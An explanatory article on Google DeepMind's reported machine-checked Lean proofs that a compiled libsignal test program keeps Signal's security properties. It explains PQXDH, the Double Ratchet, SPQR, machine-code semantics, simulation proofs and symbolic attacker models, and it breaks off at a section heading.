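# How Google DeepMind's Lean Proofs Connect Signal's Security Guarantees to Machine Code

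## Signal's protocol and machine-checked proof

Signal is a free messaging app, and its encryption protocol also runs inside WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that AlphaProof Code, its system of AI agents, had mathematically proved that a compiled program containing Signal's own code keeps several of the protocol's security promises. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the result, and *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical account on the same day. The papers report about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. They describe the work as the first to connect protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. That implementation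 is libsignal, Signal's own library, written mainly in Rust.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents verified a small command-line test program that handles one-to-one sessions and messages. The program is linked with libsignal but uses only part of the library. The proof did not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from things like timing) or WhatsApp's software, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, an article on the news site VPNLab.io. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined.

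### PQXDH: the first shared secret

Signal encrypts each message between two users, conventionally called Alice and Bob, with a key that both must hold. They therefore need a shared secret before the first message, but they can communicate only through a server that may be hostile, and Bob's phone may be off when Alice wants to write. PQXDH (Post-Quantum Extended Diffie-Hellman) is the handshake for this situation. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) sets out its steps.

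The handshake combines two older tools, Diffie-Hellman key exchange and a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM). In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, Alice picks a large random number *a* as her private key and publishes *aG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Bob does the same with *b* and *bG*. Alice computes *a*(*bG*), Bob computes *b*(*aG*), and both get *abG*. An eavesdropper who sees only *aG* and *bG* would have to recover *a* or *b*. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers cannot solve at these sizes but a large quantum computer could. With a KEM, anyone who has Bob's public KEM key can generate a random secret and a ciphertext from which only Bob's private key can recover that secret. Kret and Schmidt require a KEM that resists quantum computers, and give CRYSTALS-Kyber-1024 as an example.

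Bob prepares by uploading public keys to the server. His identity key *IK_B* is permanent, and he replaces his signed prekey *SPK_B* perhaps every week or month. He also uploads batches of one-time prekeys *OPK_B* and one-time KEM keys, each good for a single handshake, and a "last-resort" KEM key for when the one-time KEM keys run out. He signs the signed prekey and all the KEM keys with his identity key.

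When Alice wants to write to Bob, her phone fetches one bundle of these keys and checks the signatures. If any check fails, she must abort. Otherwise she generates a throwaway "ephemeral" key *EK_A*, runs the KEM to get a secret *SS* and its ciphertext, and computes:

```
DH1 = DH(IK_A, SPK_B)
DH2 = DH(EK_A, IK_B)
DH3 = DH(EK_A, SPK_B)
DH4 = DH(EK_A, OPK_B)
SK  = KDF(DH1 || DH2 || DH3 || DH4 || SS)
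```

The double bars join the values end to end. KDF stands for key-derivation function, which turns the joined values into 32 bytes that look random to anyone who does not know the input. If the server has no one-time curve prekey left, Alice omits DH4. She then deletes the ephemeral private key, the Diffie-Hellman outputs and *SS*, and sends Bob her identity key, her ephemeral public key, the KEM ciphertext, labels for the prekeys she used, and a first encrypted message. When Bob's phone comes back online, it uses his private keys to compute the same *SK* and tries to decrypt the message. If decryption succeeds, it deletes the private halves of the one-time keys.

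*SK* has five inputs because computing each one requires different secrets. DH1 requires the private half of either Alice's identity key or Bob's signed prekey, and DH2 requires the private half of either Alice's ephemeral key or Bob's identity key, so together they tie *SK* to both identities. DH3 and DH4 add keys that are soon deleted, and *SS* protects against an attacker with a quantum computer. An attacker who is missing any of the five inputs cannot compute *SK*.

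The KEM in PQXDH keeps *SK* secret from someone who records the handshake today and obtains a quantum computer in twenty years. But as Kret and Schmidt acknowledge, PQXDH does not defend against someone who already has a quantum computer during the handshake. That attacker can compute Bob's identity private key from his public one, sign forged KEM keys with it and pose as Bob.

### The Double Ratchet: a new key for each message

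If Alice and Bob encrypted every message with *SK*, anyone who stole *SK* could read their whole conversation, past and future. The Double Ratchet, specified in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025), instead gives each message its own key and keeps changing the material used to derive the keys.

Its basic part is a KDF chain. The phone holds a chain key, feeds it to a KDF, and gets two outputs: a message key, which encrypts one message, and a new chain key, which replaces the old one. The function runs easily forwards, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. An illustration with three messages from Alice to Bob (the labels are for this example only):

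```
CK0  →  CK1 and MK1     MK1 encrypts message 1
CK1  →  CK2 and MK2     MK2 encrypts message 2
CK2  →  CK3 and MK3     MK3 encrypts message 3
```

Suppose a thief copies the keys off Alice's phone just after she sends message 2. By then the phone has deleted CK0, CK1, MK1 and MK2, and only CK2 remains from this chain. Even if the thief recorded the ciphertexts of messages 1 and 2, those messages stay secret, because decrypting them requires MK1 and MK2, and getting those keys from CK2 would mean reversing the KDF. But the thief can apply the KDF to CK2, just as Alice's phone will, to get MK3 and decrypt message 3. The thief can decrypt message 4 and every later message on that chain the same way.

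The key chain protects only ciphertexts that someone recorded in transit. A thief who takes the unlocked phone can still scroll up and read messages 1 and 2. The receiving phone also can't delete every key right away. When a message arrives out of order, the phone computes the keys it skipped and stores them until the missing messages arrive. If someone steals the keys before then, those messages are exposed.

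The chain alone can't restore secrecy after a theft, because its inputs are constant and the thief can compute every later key. Signal therefore adds a second ratchet. Each phone also keeps a current Diffie-Hellman key pair and puts the public half in the header of every message. When Alice's phone sees a new public key from Bob, it combines that key with its own private key, mixes the result into a "root" chain, and takes a new receiving chain from the output. It then deletes its own key pair, generates another, and repeats the calculation to get a new sending chain. Bob's phone does the same when Alice's new public key reaches it, so the two phones take turns replacing their key pairs.

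The same illustration shows how long recovery takes. The thief's copy contains CK2, the root key and Alice's current ratchet private key. Alice sends message 3, and the thief reads it. Bob replies with a new ratchet public key in the header. Alice's phone derives the key for his reply from that public key and her old ratchet private key. The thief has both, so can read the reply too. Alice's phone then generates a new key pair, and her next message depends on a Diffie-Hellman output between her new key and Bob's. The thief has neither private key and can't read the conversation from message 4 onwards, provided they have only been listening. A thief who uses the stolen keys to write to Bob in Alice's name can insert a ratchet key of their own and keep their access.

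### SPQR and the Triple Ratchet

All the fresh material in the Double Ratchet comes from Diffie-Hellman, which brings the quantum computer back into the picture. Take an attacker who records the traffic for years, copies Alice's keys once, and later acquires a quantum computer. The copied root key supplies a starting point, the recorded headers supply every ratchet public key, and the quantum computer turns those into every later Diffie-Hellman output. For this attacker message 4 is as readable as message 3, and so is everything after it. (Without the theft the attacker gets nowhere, since the root key descends from *SK* and the KEM protects *SK*.)

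Signal introduced SPQR, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet, in October 2025 to deal with this case. SPQR runs alongside the Double Ratchet and feeds fresh secrets from a KEM into its own chain. A Diffie-Hellman public key on the curve Signal uses takes 32 bytes, which fits easily in a message header, whereas the KEM's public keys and ciphertexts each take more than a thousand. SPQR therefore splits them into pieces and attaches the pieces to ordinary messages. A new secret is ready only after enough pieces have crossed in both directions, so recovery takes more messages against a quantum attacker than against an ordinary one.

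In the Triple Ratchet, the phone encrypts each message with a key it derives by putting one key from the Double Ratchet and one from SPQR through a KDF. Reading a message requires both keys, so even if the newer KEM mathematics had a flaw, messages would be at least as secure as with the Double Ratchet alone.

### What the security properties promise

Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs establish forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy. The definitions below are informal and leave open many details that a formal version has to specify.

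Plain secrecy comes first because most of the other guarantees modify it. An attacker who controls the network but holds none of the keys that protect a conversation cannot read it. If a thief steals the phone of Carol, who chats with both Alice and Bob, the thief can read Carol's chats but not the chat between Alice and Bob, which uses separate keys.

Forward secrecy means that a theft of keys does not expose what came before it. Messages 1 and 2 above are the standard case. For the handshake, suppose a thief copies all of Bob's private keys in December. According to Kret and Schmidt, whether the thief can compute the *SK* that Bob and Alice agreed on in March depends on the server's stock of one-time prekeys. If the March handshake used a one-time prekey of either sort and Bob's phone deleted it as specified, the thief cannot compute the *SK*. If the one-time prekeys had run out, the thief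 can compute it from Bob's identity key and the prekeys used in that handshake, provided the phone still has them. Bob's phone limits the damage by replacing its signed prekeys often.

Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes secret again some time after keys are stolen. If spyware copies Alice's keys once and is then gone, the stolen keys cannot decrypt the first message she sends after Bob's next reply, as in the illustration. Perrin and colleagues call this property "break-in recovery" and call forward secrecy "forward security".

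Authentication means that when Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, Alice's phone sent it to Bob. A thief who has Alice's identity private key can pose as Alice. A thief who has stolen the private half of Bob's signed prekey can also pose as Alice when writing to Bob, because DH1 combines Alice's identity key with Bob's signed prekey and can be computed with either private half. The thief generates the ephemeral key and uses it to compute the remaining values. Kret and Schmidt call this attack key-compromise impersonation, and it remains possible until Bob deletes the stolen prekey.

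Even without theft, authentication is limited because the protocol ties messages to keys but does not verify whose keys they are. At the start of a chat, the app asks Signal's server for the contact's public key, and a compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead (Hess, 2026, *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats*). For years, the only way to catch this was for users to compare "safety numbers" in person or over a channel they trusted. Signal has since added Automatic Key Verification, in which three independent auditors check that the system that confirms users' keys works correctly. Hess's company, the security firm Trail of Bits, runs one of the auditors.

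Finally, handshake secrecy means that only Alice and Bob can compute *SK*. A thief who has copied only Bob's identity private key and records Alice's handshake can compute DH2, because Alice's ephemeral public key is sent unencrypted. The thief still cannot compute DH1, DH3 or *SS*, so *SK* stays secret. If the thief also controls the server, they can generate their own prekeys, sign them with the stolen identity key, and send them to Alice. Her signature checks succeed, and the thief can compute *SK* because they know the private half of every key on Bob's side. Whether the handshake is secret therefore depends on which keys the attacker has, when the attacker got them, and whether the attacker listens or interferes.

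### Specifications, proofs and Lean

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do or guarantee, with every condition spelled out. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe formal verification as stating such properties and then proving mathematically that the system has them. Because a proof covers all inputs, not just the ones a test tries, it rules out every bug or attack that would violate the stated property.

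A proof shows that a program meets its specification as stated, but the specification may omit a necessary condition. Suppose a function should return the larger of two non-negative whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and its specification requires only that the result be at least *a* and at least *b*. A correct proof could show that a program returning *a* + *b* meets this specification, because the specification doesn't also require the result to equal *a* or *b*. Anybody would notice this omission for such a small function, but a specification of post-compromise security for a messaging protocol is much longer, and an omission in it is harder to see.

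Lean is a programming language in which people write programs, specifications and proofs together. A statement in Lean is a type, just as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "every *n* has property P" is a function that takes any *n* and returns a proof that *n* has P. Checking a proof means checking that each part has the required type, which is mechanical even when the proof is ingenious.

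The Lean kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, checks each proof. People rarely write the full proof object by hand. They write commands called tactics ("simplify this", "split into cases"), and Lean builds the object from them. Tactics can be complicated and contain errors without endangering the result, because the kernel examines the finished object and rejects it if any step fails. Programmers have also written independent kernels in several languages, so a sceptic can check the same proof with more than one.

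The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, which makes it well suited to proofs written by AI. If a language model misreads the problem or writes an invalid argument, the kernel rejects the proof. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a proof from AlphaProof Code's prover agents counts only if the kernel checks it against the approved specification. When Schneier (2026) covered the news on his security blog in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, one commenter asked who was going to read six million lines. Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do need to review the specifications, because the kernel cannot determine whether a statement captures what Signal's users care about. According to the passage Schneier quotes from DeepMind's announcement, human experts review every specification.

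### From design to source code to machine code

Everything so far about Alice, Bob and their keys describes a design. Researchers had analysed that design mathematically well before 2026, with good results. Before a phone can run it, programmers must turn the design into source code, and a compiler must turn the source code into machine code. Either step can introduce a security flaw that the design does not have.

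Mistakes in the source code are the more familiar danger. Microsoft's article on its own cryptographic library, *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, lists arithmetic errors, missing bounds checks and wrong state transitions as typical mistakes, any one of which can break the security of a sound design. Microsoft adds that shipped code seldom resembles the clean algorithm in a standard, because programmers have reworked it for speed and particular processors.

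Mistakes in a protocol like Signal's can be especially hard to notice, as two invented cases show. In the first, a programmer forgets to delete old chain keys. Every message still encrypts and decrypts correctly and every ordinary test passes, but forward secrecy is lost, because a thief who finds CK0 on the phone can compute MK1 and MK2 from it. In the second, the program never checks the signature on Bob's prekeys. Kret and Schmidt describe the consequence, since a designer might be tempted to leave the signature out on purpose. A malicious server can give Alice forged prekeys, record the handshake, and compute *SK* if it later steals Bob's identity key. Alice and Bob would notice nothing unusual with an honest server.

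The compiler is a less obvious source of trouble. It translates Rust into instructions for a processor, in this case one that uses AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. Rust's named variables and types don't exist at that level, where there are only a few dozen registers and numbered bytes of memory. Compilers are large programs with bugs of their own, and even a correct one can defeat a programmer's intention. For example, a program may include a line that overwrites a key with zeros once the key is no longer needed. Because nothing reads that memory afterwards, an optimising compiler may remove the line unless the programmer takes special care to prevent it.

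The source code also doesn't always determine what the program will do. If two 64-bit numbers in Rust add up to more than 64 bits can hold, the program stops with an error under the compiler's default settings for testing, but drops the excess and continues under the default settings for release. The compiled machine code determines which of these happens.

A proof about source code therefore depends on most or all of the compiler being correct. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which also uses Lean. One tool extracts an intermediate form that the Rust compiler produces during compilation, another translates it into Lean, and people or AI agents prove theorems about the translation. The advantage of working from this form is that Rust's type rules guarantee a good deal about how a program uses memory, so the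 translation can leave out most of the low-level detail. However, the proof doesn't cover anything the compiler does after that stage.

Chaudhuri and colleagues had their agents prove theorems about the compiled program. If the compiler had mistranslated a signature check in a way that broke one of the stated guarantees, no valid proof of that guarantee would exist. Cryptography researchers have long had this reason to work at the lowest level, where there is less to trust, but the work has always been laborious. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, by Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, calls verifying assembly code (machine code in human-readable form) against a realistic model of the machine a challenging task. At the level of registers and bytes, the agents could not rely on Rust's types to show that two pieces of data occupy different parts of memory, so they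 had to prove that too.

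## The links from security goal to machine instruction

### The program that DeepMind verified

A proof about machine code applies to one particular file. DeepMind's researchers produced that file by compiling version 0.105.4 of libsignal, together with a smaller library called spqr, for 64-bit ARM machines running Linux. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that they used the standard Rust compiler and reasoned about the resulting executable. The spqr library contains Signal's own Rust code for SPQR, a ratchet that sends its KEM keys in pieces. The usual cryptographic libraries have no functions for working on a key piece by piece. Cryspen, a company that writes and verifies cryptographic software, supplied these functions at the request of Signal's developers, as it describes in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*.

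Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, puts the verified code at about 560 KB, or 140,000 instructions, and calls the test program libsignal-cli. The two figures are equivalent because every AArch64 instruction takes four bytes. The 6.5 million lines of Lean come to about 46 lines of proof per instruction, although some of them deal with the protocol rather than any instruction.

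Libsignal can't run on its own because it is a library, a collection of functions that an app calls when it needs to set up a session or decrypt a message. It has no first instruction at which a run would begin. Parts of a Rust library may not exist as machine code until a program uses them, because the compiler translates a generic function, one that works with many types of data, only when a program calls it with particular types. So anyone who wants to prove a theorem about the library's machine code has to pick a program that calls it. A command-line program would be a better first choice than the Signal app because it has much less code around the library. A proof about the app's whole file would also have to deal with its screens, notifications and message database.

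The test program exposes the PQXDH handshake and the encryption and decryption of messages under the Triple Ratchet. The proof leaves out key generation, so the theorems assume that the keys already exist.

### What one instruction does

A proof about 140,000 instructions requires a mathematical definition of what each kind of instruction does. This definition, called the machine-code semantics, describes the machine's state at one moment and gives a rule that turns each state into the next.

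The state of an AArch64 program includes 31 general-purpose 64-bit registers, x0 to x30. It also includes the stack pointer, some wider registers for vector arithmetic, four one-bit flags that record the outcome of comparisons, and the byte stored at each memory address. The program counter, pc, holds the address of the next instruction.

The following textbook example is not from DeepMind's development. A program keeps a count of messages in memory and uses three instructions to add one to it. The second column shows each instruction as the number the processor reads, in hexadecimal.

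```
address   code       instruction
800       F9400001   ldr x1, [x0]     load the number at address x0 into x1
804       91000421   add x1, x1, #1   add 1 to x1
808       F9000001   str x1, [x0]     store x1 at address x0
```

Suppose that x0 contains the address 5000, that the count there is 41, and that x1 contains a leftover 7. The run goes like this:

```
             pc     x0     x1    count at 5000
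start        800    5000    7    41
after ldr    804    5000   41    41
after add    808    5000   42    41
after str    812    5000   42    42
```

The rule for the middle instruction sets x1 to (x1 + 1) mod 2^64, adds 4 to pc, and leaves every other register and every byte of memory unchanged. Most of the work in a long proof depends on that last condition. Without it, nobody could prove that an unrelated addition leaves a key in memory unchanged.

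The semantics also has to include a decoder, because the processor reads 91000421 and not the word "add". In that number, the leading bits select 64-bit addition of a constant, twelve bits further along contain the constant 1, and two groups of five bits name the source and destination registers. Flipping a single bit turns it into D1000421, which subtracts 1. Loads and stores need a rule for byte order as well. The count takes up the eight bytes from 5000 to 5007, lowest byte first, so the load sets

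```
x1 = mem[x0] + 256·mem[x0+1] + 256²·mem[x0+2] + … + 256⁷·mem[x0+7]
```

The bytes also determine what happens on overflow. The plain `add` above has no overflow check, so adding 1 to a count of 2^64 − 1 gives 0, and any proof about these bytes has to account for that.

Such definitions are long but fairly dull, and people can test them against real chips. *LNSym*, a separate Lean simulator for Arm machine code, includes conformance tests that run only on an AArch64 machine.

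### From one instruction to every run

If *step* is the rule that takes a state to the next one, then the state after three instructions is step(step(step(*s*))). With 41 in memory this is only a calculation. A proof replaces 41 with a letter. In Lean, a statement about the three instructions might look like this (again an illustration, with names invented for it):

```lean
theorem counter_goes_up (s : State) (v : BitVec 64)
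    (h_code : CodeAt s 800)
    (h_pc   : s.pc = 800)
    (h_old  : read64 s.mem (s.reg 0) = v) :
    read64 (run 3 s).mem (s.reg 0) = v + 1
```

The three lines that begin with `h_` are assumptions: the three instructions sit in memory from address 800, the program counter points to the first of them, and the eight bytes at the address in x0 contain some number *v*. The last line is the conclusion that after three steps the same eight bytes contain *v* + 1. `BitVec 64` is the type of 64-bit numbers, whose addition wraps round as the processor's does. The theorem holds for all 2^64 possible counts, whatever the other registers and the rest of memory contain. A more realistic version would also have to assume that the operating system lets the program write to that address, because otherwise the store crashes the program.

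Nobody can treat a whole program as one long nest of steps. The usual method is to cut the code into segments and attach a condition to each cut. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds when a run enters the code C, then Q holds when the run leaves it. Segments join by a simple rule:

```
from  {P} C1 {Q}  and  {Q} C2 {R}  conclude  {P} C1; C2 {R}
```

If a program calls a function from fifty places, one such proof covers every call, as long as each caller meets the condition P. A conditional jump splits the proof into two cases. A loop needs induction, because the number of passes may depend on the input.

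A loop might copy a 32-byte key eight bytes at a time. The proof must show that after *i* passes, the first 8*i* bytes of the copy match the original. This holds trivially for *i* = 0. If it holds after *i* passes, the next pass copies eight more bytes, so it also holds after *i* + 1. After four passes, the whole copy matches.

That argument fails if the two regions overlap. Suppose the original is at addresses 6000 to 6031 and the copy goes to 6008 to 6039. The first pass writes the key's first eight bytes to 6008, overwriting its second eight bytes. The second pass reads those same first eight bytes from 6008 and writes them to 6016. At the end, the "copy" is the same eight bytes repeated four times, so an attacker has to guess 64 random bits instead of 256. The program would report no error. The proof therefore needs the extra assumption that the regions don't overlap. Without Rust's types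 to rule out overlap, somebody has to prove, for every piece of code that calls the loop, that the two starting addresses are at least 32 bytes apart.

Optimised code makes all of this worse. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives an example from a separate project, in which the security firms Zellic and V12 built a Lean model of x86 (Intel-type) programs. A standard function that compares two pieces of text compiles to 14 instructions with 4 branches in a simple C library for RISC-V, another kind of processor. The version his team had to reason about, from the C library that most Linux systems use, has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. The same specification could cover both versions, but the proofs would have little in common.

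### Why the compiler drops out

The counter theorem is about twelve bytes at address 800. It does not refer to Rust, and it would be true however those bytes were produced. Proving it shows that this compiler output has the stated property, but does not show that the compiler is correct. A compiler bug that turned the addition into a subtraction would make the theorem unprovable, but the compiler could still have bugs that do not affect the theorem.

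A proof about source code relies on the compiler being correct, and the method in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* also relies on the two tools that translate the program into Lean. A proof about the compiled file relies instead on a correct definition of the machine instructions. Leip argues that this is preferable because a complete model of machine code is simpler than one of a source language. This approach also works for code from any compiler and for code written directly in assembly language.

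According to Antipov, DeepMind's result holds for a specific AArch64 build, so the theorem covers only that file. A newer compiler might use different registers or place functions at different addresses, and the old proof would not cover the new file even if Signal's source code hadn't changed. A proof about source code still holds after recompilation and applies to several kinds of processor, but it requires trusting the compiler. Because Signal updates the library often, needing a new proof for each build is a serious disadvantage of the machine-code approach, unless producing one takes little effort.

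Working on the compiled file also doesn't automatically catch everything a compiler can break. In the previous section's example, the compiler removes the code that overwrites a key with zeros. Whether this breaks a theorem about forward secrecy depends on what the people stating the theorem assume a thief can steal. The theorem is false if the thief gets all of the program's memory, because that includes the leftover key. But if the thief gets only the session record that the program keeps for later use, the theorem doesn't cover the leftover key and may still have a correct proof.

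### From the instructions to what the program does

Forward secrecy and authentication are statements about Alice, Bob and an attacker, while the AArch64 semantics describes registers and memory. Chaudhuri and colleagues start with the semantics, then present the guarantees about the binary (the compiled file), and then the proofs of Signal's security properties. They have published the Lean development, including the exact statements. Signal's theorems are long, so a much smaller invented program is better for showing how one level supports the next.

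Let Alice and Bob share a secret key *k*. With each message *m* Alice sends a tag, MAC(*k*, *m*), where MAC (message authentication code) is a function that nobody can feasibly compute for a new message without the key. Bob's program reads a message and a tag, computes the tag for itself, and prints the message only if the two tags agree. The aim is to prove that Bob's program prints only messages that Alice sent. Four statements lead there:

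```
Instructions   a run gets past the comparison only if the two tags in memory are equal
Program        if the program prints m, the tag that came with m equals MAC(k, m)
Protocol       with an attacker in control of the network, Bob accepts m
               only if it arrives with the tag MAC(k, m)
Security       if Bob accepts m, then Alice sent m
```

The comparison might compile to these four instructions, with tags of eight bytes:

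```
ldr  x2, [x0]     load the tag that arrived
ldr  x3, [x1]     load the tag that the program computed
cmp  x2, x3       set the flag Z to 1 if they are equal, otherwise to 0
b.ne reject       if Z is 0, jump to "reject"
```

If the received tag is 900 and the correct tag is 901, `cmp` sets Z to 0 and execution jumps to "reject". The only assumption so far is the semantics of the instructions, and the conclusion is the statement about instructions in the list above.

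Suppose the compiler had used the four-byte variants of these instructions instead of the eight-byte ones. The program would still accept honest messages. In a test with random wrong tags, it would reject nearly all of them, because a random tag matches the right one in four particular bytes only about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a forger's chance of success per attempt would rise from one in 2^64 to one in 2^32. The fault would show up immediately in the proof, because equality of four bytes does not imply equality of eight.

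Getting from there to the statement about the program requires several more facts. Register x0 must hold the address of the tag that arrived with this message. Register x1 must hold the address of a correctly computed MAC(*k*, *m*), which requires either proving or assuming that the code that computes it is correct. No instruction in between may have overwritten either tag. There must also be no other route to the instruction that prints the message, such as an error routine that prints whatever it was working on. The word "only" in the specification makes this a claim about all the code that a run can reach, so a proof about a few important functions would not be enough.

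The result is a binary-level guarantee, a statement about what the compiled file does in every run, with no reference to the code inside it. Because programs exchange data with the world through the operating system, such a statement also needs assumptions about the operating system. Leip describes a real guarantee of this kind for a small x86 program. It covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including the preparation that the C library does before the program's own code begins. Every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during the preparation, but the theorem still restricts what the program can have written as output. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the processor is the particular model on the team's test machine, that Linux does not refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside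 interferes with the program.

A security theorem can reasonably allow for crashes, since a program that stops before it prints anything has not accepted a forged message. However, a version of Bob's program that crashes on every input also satisfies the statement "if the program prints *m*, the tag is right", because it never prints. To exclude this trivial solution, the specification must also require that the program prints *m* whenever the tag is right, or somebody must at least run the program and check that honest messages arrive.

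### From the program to the protocol

The statement about Bob's program covers only that program and its input. Security depends on what happens when Alice's and Bob's programs run on a network where an attacker reads everything and can change, delay, repeat or invent messages. Researchers study this with a protocol-level model, in which Bob is a short list of rules: on receiving *m* and *t*, if *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), accept *m*. The model has no registers or memory addresses, so the proof has to show that the real program does only what the rules allow.

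A standard way to show this goes by the name of simulation. One first defines a relation R between states of the machine and states of the model. For the toy program, R(*s*, *a*) could mean that the eight bytes at a certain address in the machine state *s* are the key *k* in the model state *a*, and that both have accepted the same messages. For a messenger like Signal, such a relation would have to match the bytes of a session with its root key, its chain keys, its message numbers and the keys it has kept for late messages. Then one proves two things:

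```
1.  R holds between the starting states.
2.  If R(s, a) holds, and the program goes from s to s' while it reads
    input i and writes output o, then the model can go from a to some a'
    with the same i and o, and R(s', a') holds.
```

Induction on the number of inputs shows that the model can reproduce any exchange the program can have with the outside world. Anything true of all the model's exchanges is therefore also true of all the program's exchanges.

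The model must allow everything the program does, but it can also allow more. If a programmer left out the tag check, the program would print a message that had a wrong tag. The model would have no matching step, so the attempt to prove the second condition would fail at that point. If the model lets Bob do things that the real program never does, the security theorem becomes harder to prove, but its conclusion still applies to the program.

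This works for authentication, but secrecy needs more care. Suppose the model lets Bob send receipts padded with eight arbitrary bytes, and the program fills those bytes with the key. The simulation succeeds because the model allows each of these receipts. An attacker learns nothing from the padding in the model, where it could be anything, but can read the key from the real receipt. Specialists in formal methods have known about this problem for decades. A stricter specification solves it by fixing the output exactly, for example by requiring the padding to be zeros.

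Random numbers need similar treatment because a machine-code semantics has no probabilities. When a program asks the operating system for random bytes, the semantics represents them as one more input, which could have any value. The guarantee about the binary is therefore an equation, *o* = F(*s*, *i*, *r*), in which the output *o* depends in a specified way on the state *s*, the input *i* and the random bytes *r*. The assumption that an attacker cannot predict *r* enters only at the protocol level. The machine state described above also has no clock, so two runs can count as identical even if one takes twice as long as the other. No theorem stated in these terms can cover timing leaks.

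### The security theorem

The argument at the top of the chain is about cryptography, and for the toy protocol it is short. It assumes that only Alice and Bob have *k*, that only Alice computes tags to send, and that nobody without *k* can produce a valid tag for a message Alice has not tagged. By the protocol statement, Bob accepts *m* only with the tag MAC(*k*, *m*). The tag must have come from Alice, so she sent *m*. Signal's properties need far longer arguments, and Chaudhuri and colleagues give two kinds: proofs in a symbolic model, which treats the cryptography as perfect, and proofs in a computational model, which limits an attacker's probability of success.

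As worded, the toy theorem allows an attacker to replay messages. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message asking him to pay someone ten pounds, and an attacker records it and delivers it a hundred times. Bob's program prints it a hundred times, and the theorem is still true because Alice did send that message. A stronger theorem would require Alice to have sent the message once for each time Bob's program accepts it, and the toy program does not satisfy that requirement. To satisfy it, the protocol would need something like Signal's message numbers and one-use message keys, and Bob's program would have to record what it has already accepted.

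Together, the four statements imply that if Bob's program prints *m*, then Alice sent *m*. This holds for every run of this file on a processor that behaves as the semantics describes, provided that no one has stolen the key or forged a tag. The idea of proving protocol security on compiled code predates DeepMind's project. In a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework that verifies security properties on the machine code of protocol implementations for Arm and RISC-V processors. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only to be the first to prove protocol security for the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

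Because the machine model, the program's behaviour and the security theorem are all in Lean, the conclusion of one theorem serves directly as an assumption of the next, and Lean's kernel rejects the combination if they do not fit. If one tool proved a fact about the code and another assumed it in a proof about the protocol, a person would have to check that the fact meant the same thing in both, since a word like "equal" or "accepts" may have slightly different definitions in the two tools.

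This also reduces what people have to read. In the toy chain, a bad choice of the statement about the comparison or of the simulation relation R would have made the proof impossible to complete, but it could not have made the final result wrong. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* makes the same point about its intermediate specifications and loop conditions, which nobody needs to trust because Lean checks them. People need to read carefully only the definition of the machine at the bottom, the security property at the top, and the assumptions that enter along the way. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the specifications and AArch64 semantics on which their proofs rest come to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4 per cent of the length of the proofs.

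## Proofs that treat the cryptography as perfect

The argument for the toy protocol assumed that nobody without *k* can produce a valid tag for a new message. This is not quite true of real tags, because a forger could guess a valid one. In a symbolic model, such guesses never succeed because every primitive is perfect. Nobody can open a ciphertext without the key or forge a signature, but the attacker can do anything else. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao formalised this kind of attacker in the early 1980s. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a symbolic model for one of their two sets of proofs about Signal.

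### Terms and rules

A message in a symbolic model is a term, an expression that shows how somebody built the message. The encryption of *m* under the key *k* is simply enc(*m*, *k*), with no bytes and no length. A short list of rules fixes what a person can derive from the terms they already have. For a model with only pairs and encryption, four rules are enough:

```
from x and y            derive  pair(x, y)
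from pair(x, y)         derive  x and y
from m and k            derive  enc(m, k)
from enc(m, k) and k    derive  m
```

In a textbook example, Alice encrypts a door code *c* under a key *k* that only she and Bob have, and sends him the ciphertext. The attacker copies the ciphertext and has their own key *e*.

```
Without k
  starts with     enc(c, k), e
  can derive      pair(e, e), enc(enc(c, k), e), pair(e, enc(c, k)), ...
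  cannot derive   c

With k
  starts with     enc(c, k), e, k
  can derive      c, by the last rule
```

The second case takes one step. The first case needs an argument, because the attacker can derive infinitely many terms and nobody can check them all. A term is harmless if *c* and *k* occur in it only inside copies of enc(*c*, *k*). The attacker starts with two harmless terms. Pairing, splitting or encrypting harmless terms gives harmless terms. To decrypt a ciphertext, the attacker needs its key, and any key they have is harmless, so it isn't *k*. The ciphertext is therefore not enc(*c*, *k*), and its contents are harmless too. So the attacker can derive only harmless terms, and *c* on its own is not one of them.

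Much larger symbolic proofs often follow the same plan of finding a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *LeanDY* (Jeanteur, Solitro and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library for such proofs, separate from DeepMind's work. Its users prove that each step by a participant or the attacker preserves a chosen property, and then that this property implies the security goal.

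### The attacker as the network

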